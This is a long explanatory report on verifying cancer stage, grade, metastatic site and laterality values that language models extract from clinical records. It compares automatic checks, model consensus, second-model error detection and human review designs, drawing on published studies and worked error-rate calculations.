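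A hospital could also check for errors without waiting for reports. It could take a random sample of patients whose tumour board summaries came from a model and have an abstractor extract the stage, grade, metastatic sites and side from the original documents, without seeing the summary. Where the abstractor's values differed from the summary, the tumour board could judge whether the correct value would have changed its recommendation. This would provide an error rate and an estimate of how many errors affected treatment.

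## Tests of automatic checks on extracted values

Automatic checks can run on every record as soon as a model returns its output, whereas audits and incident reports find errors after someone has used the values. Each kind of check catches some errors and misses others. Many of the tests used material other than cancer stage, grade, metastatic sites and laterality.

### Quotations from the source

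One common check requires the model to quote the words that support each value. A program then searches the record for the quotation and flags the value if the words aren't there. The table shows how this check would handle three wrong answers about the invented breast cancer report, in which the cancer is in the left breast and has spread to the liver.

| Wrong answer | Quotation the model might give | Result |
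|---|---|---|
| "Liver, bone" as the metastatic sites | "Metastatic carcinoma in bone" | Caught, because these words aren't in the report |
| "Right" as the laterality | "Right breast, needle biopsy" | Missed, because these words are in the report |
| No metastatic site | None | Missed, because there is nothing to search for |

The check catches an invented value when the model also invents a quotation to support it. Like the highlighting in HARMON-E's review software, it does not catch omitted values or values taken from the wrong passage.

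Short quotations are easy to compare with extracted values, but they can also omit words that change the meaning. For example, "liver metastasis" is an exact quotation from "no evidence of liver metastasis". *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes an extraction system with this risk, because it asks the model for the minimal text supporting each value and then compares the text with the value.

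*VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer from clinical notes, addresses some of these gaps. It first searches the note for each quotation, using exact matching and several measures of similar wording. It then checks separately whether the claim is clinically valid, since a genuine quotation doesn't make a claim correct. If the model reports a symptom as absent, the system searches the note for evidence of it and sends the claim back if it finds any. This last step can catch omissions but requires a second search of the note.

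The matching rules would need changes for cancer codes. *VERGE* rejects quotations of five characters or fewer, which would exclude "pT2", "pN1a", "left" and "liver". For laterality, a longer quotation such as "Left breast, mastectomy" would be better than "left" because it shows which specimen the side belongs to. Loose matching is also risky, since a search that ignores capitalization would accept "Pn1" as support for "pN1", the mistake that Grothey and colleagues found in German prostate reports.

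Even when a quotation is genuine, it often doesn't support the whole claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about heart and diabetes guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims but fully substantiated only 37.1%. A claim about treatment may combine several facts, so a single extracted value should be easier to support, but the gap is large enough that a hospital shouldn't treat a matched quotation as proof.

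A program can also search the note for evidence instead of relying on the model's quotation. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, tested this on the records of 1,166 patients with suspected stroke. Llama 3 8B extracted facts such as diabetes, earlier strokes and stroke severity. For each value, a program retrieved the three most similar passages from the note, and the model used them to confirm or correct the value. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 86.0%.

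### Fixed answer lists

A fixed list gives the permitted values for each field, usually with an option such as "not stated". Software that enforces the list blocks impossible values, such as a breast cancer grade of 7, but not permitted values that are wrong for the patient.

In the 30 runs of Digital Registrar, no field ever had an invalid format. To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chow and colleagues removed them one after another:

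| Version of the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system, with a separate set of modules for each cancer | 88.3% |
| Separate modules removed | 83.7% |
| First step that reorganizes the report also removed | 84.4% |
| Restricted output also removed | 81.5% |
| Field list also removed from the instructions | 18.2% |

Splitting the work by cancer gained more than restricting the output. The collapse in the last row probably has little to do with misreading, because the scoring required exact matches and a model without the list couldn't know the expected wording. (The 92% average given earlier comes from a different way of combining the results.)

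A poorly designed list can cause hallucinations. The breast cancer form had slots for a score, a percentage and a positive or negative result for the HER2 protein. Chow and colleagues concluded that the unnecessary slots led the model to invent or mismatch values. Accuracy was 77.3% for HER2, compared with 98.7% for the two hormone receptors in the same 75 reports. The model also occasionally filled in a default result for a certain set of protein tests when some bowel cancer reports didn't include them.

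The form also had two fields for breast cancer stage group. The model got the anatomic group right in 74 of the 75 reports but the full group, which also uses grade and receptor status, in only 60. Some reports lacked the information needed to determine the full group, for example because a HER2 test was still pending, and the model tended to give the anatomic group instead. The team suggests allowing several possible values in such cases.

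Accuracy fell to 77.5% on 242 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Excluding 13 fields that the American reports often left out or coded differently raised it to 88.0%. How a list represents missing information therefore matters. If the list has only one "not stated" code, a model that overlooks a liver metastasis still returns a valid answer. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), which extracted data from abstracts about sarcoma patients, recommends a standard way to distinguish between a negative finding, a fact the text doesn't mention and a failed extraction.

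*Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (Hart and Bergamaschi, 2026) tested whether models recognize missing values. Of its 864 synthetic breast cancer cases, 419 contained no correct value for the field. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 99.5% of these correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B handled 96.0%. But the paper also mentions 21 false positives for Gemini, which would be 5% of the 419, so it is unclear how often Gemini invented a value.

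The models did much worse on 6,651 fields from 90 real reports. Gemini found the correct value for 87.7% of them, down from 97.8% in the synthetic cases, and Llama for 61.8%, down from 90.2%. The real test included only fields that had a value, so it couldn't measure whether the models also invented more values. The synthetic texts were often short fragments with little irrelevant information, so the 99.5% figure may be just as optimistic.

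### Rules that compare fields

A program can also check whether two extracted values are compatible. For example, a lung cancer with T1c N2a M0 is stage IIB under the current rules. If a model returns N3 and stage IIB for this patient, the program can flag the record, because N3 requires at least stage IIIB. The program can't determine which value is wrong without checking the source.

The rule misses errors that leave the fields compatible. For example, T2 N2a and T3 N2a are both stage IIIA, so confusing T2 with T3 would pass. The rule is useless if the software calculated the stage group from T, N and M, because the group will always match them. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a correct stage comes from an older TNM edition or when a breast cancer's full stage group differs from its anatomic one.

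Published tests cover simpler rules. In the stroke study, a program checked that each severity score was a whole number from 0 to 42, that yes-or-no fields contained a permitted answer and that dates were plausible. These rules raised accuracy from 64.9% to 74.8%, but a fixed answer list could have prevented many of the same errors. A similar rule can catch contradictions between the recorded sides of the neck surgery and the lymph nodes, like those in Mallick and Roy's mouth cancer study, but it would miss the error if a model recorded the wrong side in both fields.

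A better check on laterality compares two documents. Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, compared X-ray reports with the doctors' orders at the three Taiwanese hospital branches described earlier. GPT-4o first listed the body parts and sides in each report. A program then checked the list against the order, using a dictionary of what each examination can show. A chest X-ray shows both collarbones, so a report of a fracture in either one is acceptable, but a left shoulder X-ray can't show the right collarbone.

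On reports from a branch whose data hadn't been used to develop the rules, this combined method found 88.9% of the side errors, with a precision of 69.6%. GPT-4o without the rules found the same share, but with a precision of only 21.9%. For every 16 errors found, the combined method raised 7 false alarms and GPT-4o alone raised 57.

The order is a separate source, so this check can catch a wrong side that the radiologist typed. A hospital could also compare the extracted side of a breast or kidney cancer with the surgical booking, as long as the booking wasn't based on the same faulty report. The check would be less useful for chest CT scans, because the order usually gives no side.

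### Agreement among models

Several models can extract the same fields independently, and a program can then take the most common answer or flag disagreements. This can catch hallucinations, omissions and substitutions, but only where the models make different mistakes. For example, if a filter has already removed the only sentence about a liver metastasis, every model will omit the metastasis.

*Using Consensus-Based Reasoning and Large Language Models to Extract Structured Data* (Bui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test on cancer reports, covering more than 6,100 from The Cancer Genome Atlas and 510 from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Ghulam Rasool, one of the researchers, explained the system's three stages to Allerton (2026) in *AI Tackles Pathology Report Complexity*. Several models first extract each value and give a reason for it. Three other models then compare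 these answers with the report. Finally, a consensus model settles on one answer and records its reasons. Rasool said the team used several models because none was best for every field and organ.

Pathologists checked 138 randomly chosen public reports. They agreed with 96% of the extracted grades, 89% of the stages and 88% of the laterality values. If every report had both a stage and a laterality, about 15 stages and 17 laterality values were still wrong after all three steps. In the Moffitt reports, accuracy was 94% for grade and 96% for laterality. Rasool thought these reports were probably easier because a single hospital's style is more consistent.

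These scores don't measure how much the consensus added, which would require comparing it with the best single model on the same reports. An earlier version of the study, *Employing Consensus-Based Reasoning with Locally Deployed LLMs for Enabling Structured Data Extraction*, used one checking model instead of three and reached 87.6% for stage and 84.8% for laterality in the public reports. The improvement in laterality is about four reports in 138, which could easily be due to chance.

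The three checking models' ratings correlated at 0.93 or higher. All three may have been accurate, or they may have made the same mistakes. Alibaba developed two of them, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to give the same wrong answers more often. On a test with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance, but one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time.

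More accurate models also shared more of their errors. This is a problem for hospitals, which would likely choose two accurate models to check each other. Some of the shared errors may be correct answers that were counted as wrong because the reference standard was faulty.

A test outside medicine shows how shared errors weaken a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. Reviewing the questions on which models disagreed would have been better than accepting the majority answer, although it would probably also have meant reviewing many questions the majority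 got right.

Suppose one extraction model gets 100 values wrong and a second model is also wrong on 60 of them. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first for 87% of those 60 values, the two will agree on about 52 errors, and comparing their outputs will expose only about 48. The 60 is hypothetical, and the 87% may not apply to cancer fields.

Comparing repeated runs of one model is an even weaker check. In Digital Registrar, almost a quarter of the HER2 results were wrong, but the result changed between right and wrong in fewer than 1% of cases across 30 runs. Comparing the runs would therefore have revealed few of the errors.

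### A second model that looks for errors

Another option is to have a second model check the extracted values against the source. It could catch all three types of error, including omissions, because it also reads the source. Most tests have instead asked a model to find errors within a finished document, a related but different task.

The best result on cancer documents comes from a study by Peter May and colleagues, summarized in Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). The researchers planted errors in simulated oncology records, such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and conflicting laboratory values. These are the shares found in complex discharge summaries:

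| Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Oncology specialists, average | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% |

Gemma, the only one of the three models that a hospital could run on its own machines, did worse than the specialists. The detection rates don't measure how often each reviewer flagged correct text, and May and colleagues warn that false positives remain a concern.

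A study of radiology reports had much poorer results. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four faulty copies of each of 256 reports, with one planted error per copy. GPT-4.1 noticed an error in 66.5% of the 1,024 copies and Llama 3.3 in 54.0%. The rates varied widely with the type of error:

| Planted error | GPT-4.1, CT | GPT-4.1, MRI | Llama 3.3, CT | Llama 3.3, MRI |
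|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place or side | 81.7% | 49.0% | 67.3% | 33.7% |
| Physically impossible finding | 46.2% | 33.7% | 32.7% | 25.0% |
| Contradiction affecting diagnosis or stage | 88.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% | 54.8% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 61.5% | 67.3% |

One of the planted errors moved a brain lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left. If the report mentions the lesion only once, nothing else in it contradicts the error, and a reader would need the scan or another document to find it. A wrong chemotherapy regimen is more likely to conflict with something else in a summary. This may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the models differed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini reason at length before answering, whereas GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 don't. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues also deliberately used a basic prompt.

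Every report in this test contained an error, so a model that always answered "error" would have scored 100%. The study can't show how many false alarms the two models would raise on ordinary reports.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real errors. Two senior radiologists reviewed 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, and found errors in 4.6%. Qwen3, the best of five models in a preliminary test, flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. Its F1 for side errors was 0.94, though this category also included confusion between the inner and outer sides of a joint.

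The reference standard covered only errors visible in the text, so a tumour that the radiologist consistently placed on the wrong side wouldn't count. Qwen3's precision was lower for findings missing from either the description or the conclusion (83%) and for contradictions between the two (75%). Checking an extracted value requires a similar comparison between a long text and a short one, so the precision of such checks might be closer to these figures than to 90%.

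Models were worse at classifying errors than at detecting them. GPT-4.1 assigned the right category to only about two-thirds of the planted errors, and the models that classified GPT-4's reasoning errors in the Mayo Clinic study did far worse.

### False alarms when errors are rare

A checker's precision is low when errors are rare, just as MedGemma's was for the rare metastases in distant lymph nodes. Suppose a checker finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct values. In 10,000 values, it would produce these flags:

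| Share of values with an error | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. Tests with planted errors usually resemble the last row, while a hospital's records are closer to the first two. Weng and colleagues saw this effect with GPT-4o alone, which had a precision of 97.9% on a balanced test set with artificial errors and 21.9% on the real reports.

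Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried to reduce false alarms in 1,000 reports that hospital staff had not marked as faulty. In the simplest version, OpenAI's o3 looked for errors and verified them in a single step. It flagged 191 reports, of which 12 contained a real error (6.3% precision). In the best version, a small model first cut each report down to its findings and conclusion. The larger model then listed possible errors and re-examined them in a separate step. This version flagged 88 reports and found 14 real errors (15.9% precision).

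Five in six flags were still false. The simpler versions made mistakes that would matter in cancer records, such as treating "no masses" in the pelvis as contradicting metastases in the pelvic bones. The separate verification step correctly distinguished the pelvic cavity from the bones. Reviewers read only the flagged reports, so the study doesn't show how many errors all three versions missed.

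Similar problems appear when a model checks claims against medical guidelines. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), checking and correction reduced 284 hallucinations to 32 final answers with genuine errors. But only 45–51% of the claims the checker rejected were hallucinations, and two independent checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505). A system that automatically corrects every rejected value may replace correct values with wrong ones.

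False alarms should be a smaller problem for fields that models often get wrong, such as stage. As extraction improves, the same checker will raise more false alarms for each error it finds.

### How many errors flagging misses

The stroke study used two automatic checks to select most of the records for human review. One check flagged a record if the search for supporting passages found nothing similar enough. The other compared the whole extracted record with 200 earlier records that staff had validated, and flagged it if it looked unusual. Two clinicians then reviewed every flagged record and a random sample of the others.

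| Group | Records reviewed | Records with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unusual | 93 | 58 |
| Flagged for lack of supporting text | 14 | 11 |
| Not flagged, random sample | 182 | 7 |

Errors were present in 69 of the 107 flagged records (64%) but in only 3.8% of the sampled unflagged ones. Kim, Kim and Choi present the low second figure as support for the system's reliability. However, there were 1,166 − 107 = 1,059 unflagged records, so even a low error rate adds up:

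1,059 × 7/182 ≈ 41 unflagged records with an error

69 / (69 + 41) ≈ 0.63

Flagging caught about 63% of the faulty records. Because the sample contained only seven errors, it could plausibly have missed anywhere from 20 to 82 faulty records, which would put the share caught between 46% and 78%.

Even this range may be too favourable. The study reports 86.0% accuracy just before human review. If 14% of the values were wrong, at least 14% of the records, about 163, contained an error, but the calculation above accounts for only 110. If there were at least 163, flagging caught no more than 42% of them. Two clinicians had separately annotated all 1,166 records as a reference standard, so the team could have counted the missed errors directly instead of relying on a sample.

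Only 9% of the errors the reviewers identified were hallucinations. Most involved ambiguous descriptions, dates or abbreviations, such as "CA", which can mean cancer or cardiac arrest. Comparing a record with earlier ones is most likely to expose unusual combinations of values. It would rarely expose a wrong side in breast cancer, because "left" and "right" are both common.

### Models that decline to answer

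Errors would be easier to flag if models declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. Some systems, such as the one in *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence*, instead attach a confidence score to each value so that users can reject values with low scores. Both methods depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical questions with and without the option to decline. Given that option but no worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B declined 22.2% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 37.2%. If the 37.2% counts every refusal as wrong, the model was right on 47.9% (0.372/0.778) of the questions it answered, almost the same as when it had to answer everything. It therefore seems to have declined easy and hard questions alike. With worked examples in the prompt,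 it declined only 1.3%.

Other models rarely decline to answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), models graded answers to clinical questions, and the two that agreed most closely with physicians never abstained. The model in the heart registry study by Matheson and colleagues also rarely declined. When such a model is wrong, its answer gives no sign that a person should review it.

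A model may also decline to answer for different reasons. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information about the patient from passing the case to a clinician. The same distinction would be useful in extraction. If a report has no grade, the system could search for the earlier biopsy report, but if a report contains both "M0" and "Mx", a person may have to decide which to record.

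## Tests of human review

When an automatic check flags a value or a model declines to give one, a person usually has to decide the correct value. Nearly every extraction study recommends human review, but few count the errors that reviewers miss. Most experiments that do used discharge summaries, messages to patients or scan reports rather than extracted cancer fields.

### Errors the reviewer can see

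*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial at a paediatric emergency department in which clinicians caught one kind of error three times as often as another. An open-weight model running at the hospital drafted the discharge documents for 58 of the 117 children in the final analysis. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them.

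| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The numbers are small, but the gap is probably too large to be chance. A clinician who has just treated a child will notice a procedure that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the abbreviation is in the chart. In cancer notes, for example, "RT" can mean "right" or "radiotherapy". If a model reads "RT" as "right" where it means "radiotherapy", a reviewer who checks the source will find "RT" and may accept the wrong side.

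The 82% may also be too optimistic for extraction, because an abstractor has usually never met the patient. Yesil gives no figure for omissions. No discrepancy in the 117 final records was rated as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-assisted cases, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as 5%.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul edited a model's drafts for the same 50 patients. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false description, and the least experienced one left it in.

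Three other physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the edited notes as more concise than the raw drafts but less complete (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and less correct (4.38 against 4.45). The differences are small, but they suggest that reviewers sometimes removed or changed correct information.

Physicians did much worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which the patients were fictitious, so nobody could rely on memory. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. If that range is the spread across the four faulty drafts, only 25–35% of the physicians properly corrected each one. According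 to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful breakdown by error type and the only separate figure for laterality. Twelve radiologists in China read 100 emergency scan reports in which the team had planted 64 errors. The table combines the results of the four readers at each level.

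| Planted error | Senior radiologists | Attending radiologists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Missing word or finding | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Wrong word inserted | 88% | 59% | 41% |

One attending's counts by error type add up to three fewer than that reader's stated total, so the middle column may be slightly too low. Individual readers varied more than the groups did. One resident found 28% of the side errors, while one attending found all of them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier test of the same kind, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of planted errors and less senior ones caught 80.0%.

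The radiologists were proofreading reports rather than checking a model's output, and some of the errors were easier to find than a wrong extracted value would be. If a report describes a bone fragment in the left little finger and concludes that it is in the right one, a reader can find the contradiction from the report alone. A reviewer who sees only "right" in an extracted field has to open the source to check it. The radiologists also knew that they were looking for errors, and the reports contained many.

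### Errors with nothing on the page

A reviewer has to read the source to notice what the output omits. Omissions can also be among the more dangerous errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47 of 100 summaries by a 2023 version of GPT-4 left out relevant information and 42 contained a hallucination. A physician judged that only three of the errors could cause permanent harm. Two of those were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

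Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found that unaided clinicians caught 50.4% of the omissions in model-written summaries. The team then gave them a tool that highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. The abstract emphasises a rise in "coverage" to 79.0%, but this figure counts omissions that the tool highlighted as well as those the clinicians found. The clinicians' own detection rate rose only to 60.3%, and because the study had just 75 reviews, even that increase may be due to chance.

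The difference between 79.0% and 60.3% means that the clinicians did not report nearly a fifth of the omissions even though the tool had highlighted them. They may have overlooked the highlighting or disagreed that the information mattered. Disagreement about which omissions matter is common. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately judged 250 possible omissions a program had found in 25 hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71.

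Fixed fields remove much of this disagreement because reviewers only have to check whether the record contains a cancer's stage, not judge whether it is important enough to include. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar change helped AI checkers. When asked whether anything was missing from a clinical note, the models did little better than chance. They did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, although the best method still flagged only 37% of the notes that had omissions. The same approach might help human reviewers, but the study didn't test that.

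Omissions aren't always harder to spot than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues, apparently the one with patient messages, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But patient messages are short. The fastest radiologist in the Chinese study needed 109 seconds per report. At that speed, reading the 39 reports that Fuchs and colleagues kept for a typical cancer patient would take 71 minutes. A reviewer with five minutes per patient has time to check the values the model returned, but not to search the record for those it missed.

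### People working without a model

Reviewers' mistakes need to be compared with those people make when they extract everything themselves. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, using breast cancer records from five Korean hospitals. Physicians extracted the data for 1,366 cases by hand. In October 2024, two physicians used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now two years old, to extract the data for another 1,734 cases.

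| | Physicians | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Stage missing | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| Histological grade missing | 32.3% | 24.2% |
| Lymph node assessment missing | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Tumour size missing | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| Accuracy in a sample of 50 cases | 100% | 90.8% |
| Physician hours | about 1,025 | about 96 |

Neither method was clearly more complete. The physicians left out many more tumour sizes and node results, while Claude left out more stages. Claude may have omitted some stages because it was prompted not to infer them from ambiguous information. It correctly combined the findings for only 138 of the 260 patients who had more than one operation.

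The physicians' and Claude's accuracy scores are hard to compare because they have different reference standards. Four breast surgeons checked the physicians' values against the full record but checked Claude's against the extracts it had received. If an extract lacked a node result, leaving that field empty counted as correct for Claude.

The time saving is also smaller than the published 91%, because the physicians collected 89 items per case and Claude collected only 31. Physician time per item fell from about 30 seconds by hand to 6 seconds with Claude, a reduction of 79%.

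The physicians recorded 11 deaths and Claude 41. Kang and colleagues suggest that tired reviewers overlooked deaths mentioned in less obvious parts of the record. This is plausible, but the two groups contained different patients, and they acknowledge that the additional deaths could be extraction errors. The sample of 50 cases was too small to resolve this, since at Claude's rate it would contain only about one death.

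*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, because both groups of reviewers worked on the same 160 patients. The reviewers decided whether each patient had developed a skin side effect from immunotherapy, and a specialist dermatologist set the reference standard. Two reviewers worked alone, while two others saw GPT-4o's answer and the passages that supported it.

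| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Affected patients found | 79% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Agreement between the two reviewers (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 |

In a separate test on notes from 100 patients, GPT-4o alone found 82% of the affected patients, so the assisted reviewers seem to have done better than either the model or people working alone. But each group had only two reviewers, so the assisted pair may have been better at the task to begin with. Lu and colleagues also don't report how often the assisted reviewers accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4o, which would be the most direct measure of over-reliance.

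They state that the model cut review time by about half. This estimate comes from a survey in which the reviewers estimated their own times. A figure caption instead gives 15 minutes without the model and 10 with it, a reduction of a third.

### Which values to check

A hospital or registry can review every extracted value, only flagged values, or a random sample. It can also have a person extract the same fields without seeing the model's answers, or require extra checks where an error would do the most harm. No study has compared all these designs, but a rough calculation shows how they differ.

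Suppose a model extracts four fields for each of 1,000 patients and gets 3% of the 4,000 values wrong, or 120. A reviewer takes one minute to check a value and catches 65% of errors, about the average for the radiologists in the Chinese study. Automatic flags cover a tenth of the values and 60% of the errors. A person takes three minutes to extract a value from scratch and repeats 10% of the model's errors. Someone then correctly settles every disagreement between that person and the model. Apart from the 65%, these numbers are invented.

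| Design | Reviewer time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Check every value | 67 hours | 42 |
| Check flagged values | 7 hours | 73 |
| Check a random 5% | 3 hours | 116 |
| Extract every value again, without seeing the model's answers | 200 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | 12 |
| Extract one high-stakes field again in the same way | 50 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | 93, of which 3 are in that field |

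#### Every value

In this example, reviewing every value still leaves about a third of the errors in place, and the real share could easily be higher. At a 3% error rate, a reviewer confirms about 32 correct values for every wrong one, and staying attentive is hard when nearly every value is right. The experiments above don't measure this effect well because errors were so common in them. Biro and colleagues, for example, put errors in 4 of 18 drafts, and most physicians still missed them.

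Reviewing every output can also cancel out the time saved. Song and colleagues found that the median time to write a discharge note fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds when physicians edited a draft, but they had written notes on the same patients about an hour earlier, which probably made the second round faster. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt their workload had fallen. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply.

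Reviewers waste time when they check output that nobody needs. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a New York health system generated drafts for every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Staff used only about a fifth of the drafts. An extraction system that fills 100 fields when a tumour board needs ten would create the same problem, leaving reviewers less time to check the stage and grade.

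#### Flagged values

Flagging reduces the work of review, but reviewers can't correct unflagged errors they never see. In the stroke study described earlier, flags caught at most about 63% of the faulty records. Many flags are also false. Shen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 ordinary emergency scan reports, and it flagged 207, of which 117 had real errors. The team gives 14.6% (117/800) as the error rate in these reports, but this assumes the model missed no errors. For laterality, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test of a commercial tool in which 64% of 898 flagged reports were false alarms.

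Flags save much less time for omissions than for hallucinations. The tool that Bedi and colleagues tested could find 83–95% of hallucinations by flagging 8–24% of the sentences in the summaries. To find about 90% of omissions, it had to highlight sentences in the source instead:

| Source | Share of source sentences highlighted |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 26% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 29% |
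| Intensive care database, hospital records | 62% |
| One hospital's records for discharge summaries | 66% |

For the last group, a reviewer would still have to read about 236 sentences per patient. The tool searched for anything important, so a search limited to stage, grade, metastatic sites and side should highlight far less, although a long cancer record may mention the stage dozens of times.

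#### Random samples

Checking a random sample corrects very few errors, but it estimates how many there are, which helps a researcher decide whether the data are good enough to use. Kang and colleagues checked 18 fields in each of 50 cases and found 83 errors in 900 values, or 9.2%. If the other 1,684 cases had the same error rate, about 2,800 wrong values remained in those fields.

Small samples often miss rare but serious errors. If 1% of patients have the wrong side recorded, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. A hospital would need to review about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and more if reviewers sometimes miss a wrong side.

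Researchers may not want to label even a small sample by hand. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams on Libretto, a tool that lets clinicians set up their own extraction tasks. Only two of the 14 tasks worked without substantial revision. The clinicians knew from experience which notes to trust and how to handle conflicting ones, but struggled to put this knowledge into a prompt.

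They also wanted to check results as they went, without spending time on manual labelling or giving up rigour. These aims partly conflict. Reading a few outputs is a good way to find a badly worded instruction, but it doesn't measure the error rate, especially for omissions. Each revision of the prompt also changes the errors, so a sample checked last month may be a poor guide to the current output. A practical compromise is to revise the prompt using quick checks, then label a new random sample once the prompt is final.

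#### Extraction without seeing the model's answers

An abstractor who extracts the fields independently can expose all three types of error. If the model omits a liver metastasis that the abstractor records, their answers will differ and someone will check the source.

The abstractor must not see the model's answer first. In the Seoul study, the physicians' edited notes were closer in wording to the model's drafts than to the notes they had written themselves for the same patients (0.83 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of that similarity arises because it is convenient to leave acceptable text alone, but a physician who starts from a draft is also less likely to add what the draft omits. In the study by Lu and colleagues, agreement between the assisted reviewers was high, but both saw GPT-4o's answer, so they may sometimes have agreed because they followed the same wrong suggestion.

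Independent extraction gives up most of the time saving and requires a third person to settle disagreements. If the model and the abstractor disagreed on 29% of values, as the two physicians in the head and neck study did, that person would have to settle 1,160 of the 4,000 values in the example. The remaining errors are those both extractors make, for instance because a report is ambiguous or contains the wrong side. This design makes more sense for a sample, or for one or two important fields, than for every value.

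#### High-stakes fields

The rules for staging and treatment show where extra checks would be most useful. Checking a Gleason score of 7 matters most when the patient's PSA is below 10, because reversing 3+4 and 4+3 then changes the risk group. A reviewer could read the original pathology report for every such patient, which would take a few minutes each. For a lung cancer with affected lymph nodes, the reviewer could confirm on the scan which side the tumour and the nodes are on.

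A check that depends on the extracted values can fail because of the errors it is meant to catch. If the model misses the 4+3 core in a biopsy and returns 3+3, the score is 6 and nobody checks the report. If it omits a metastasis, a rule that requires a second look at every metastatic cancer won't apply. It would be safer to have someone read the stage, grade, metastatic sites and side in the original reports before any operation, course of radiotherapy or decision not to treat. This would take more work than checking only the patients whom the extracted values select, and it would still miss patients whom a wrong value had kept from being considered for a treatment. A hospital could find some of those patients by also reviewing a random sample of the people its software had screened out.
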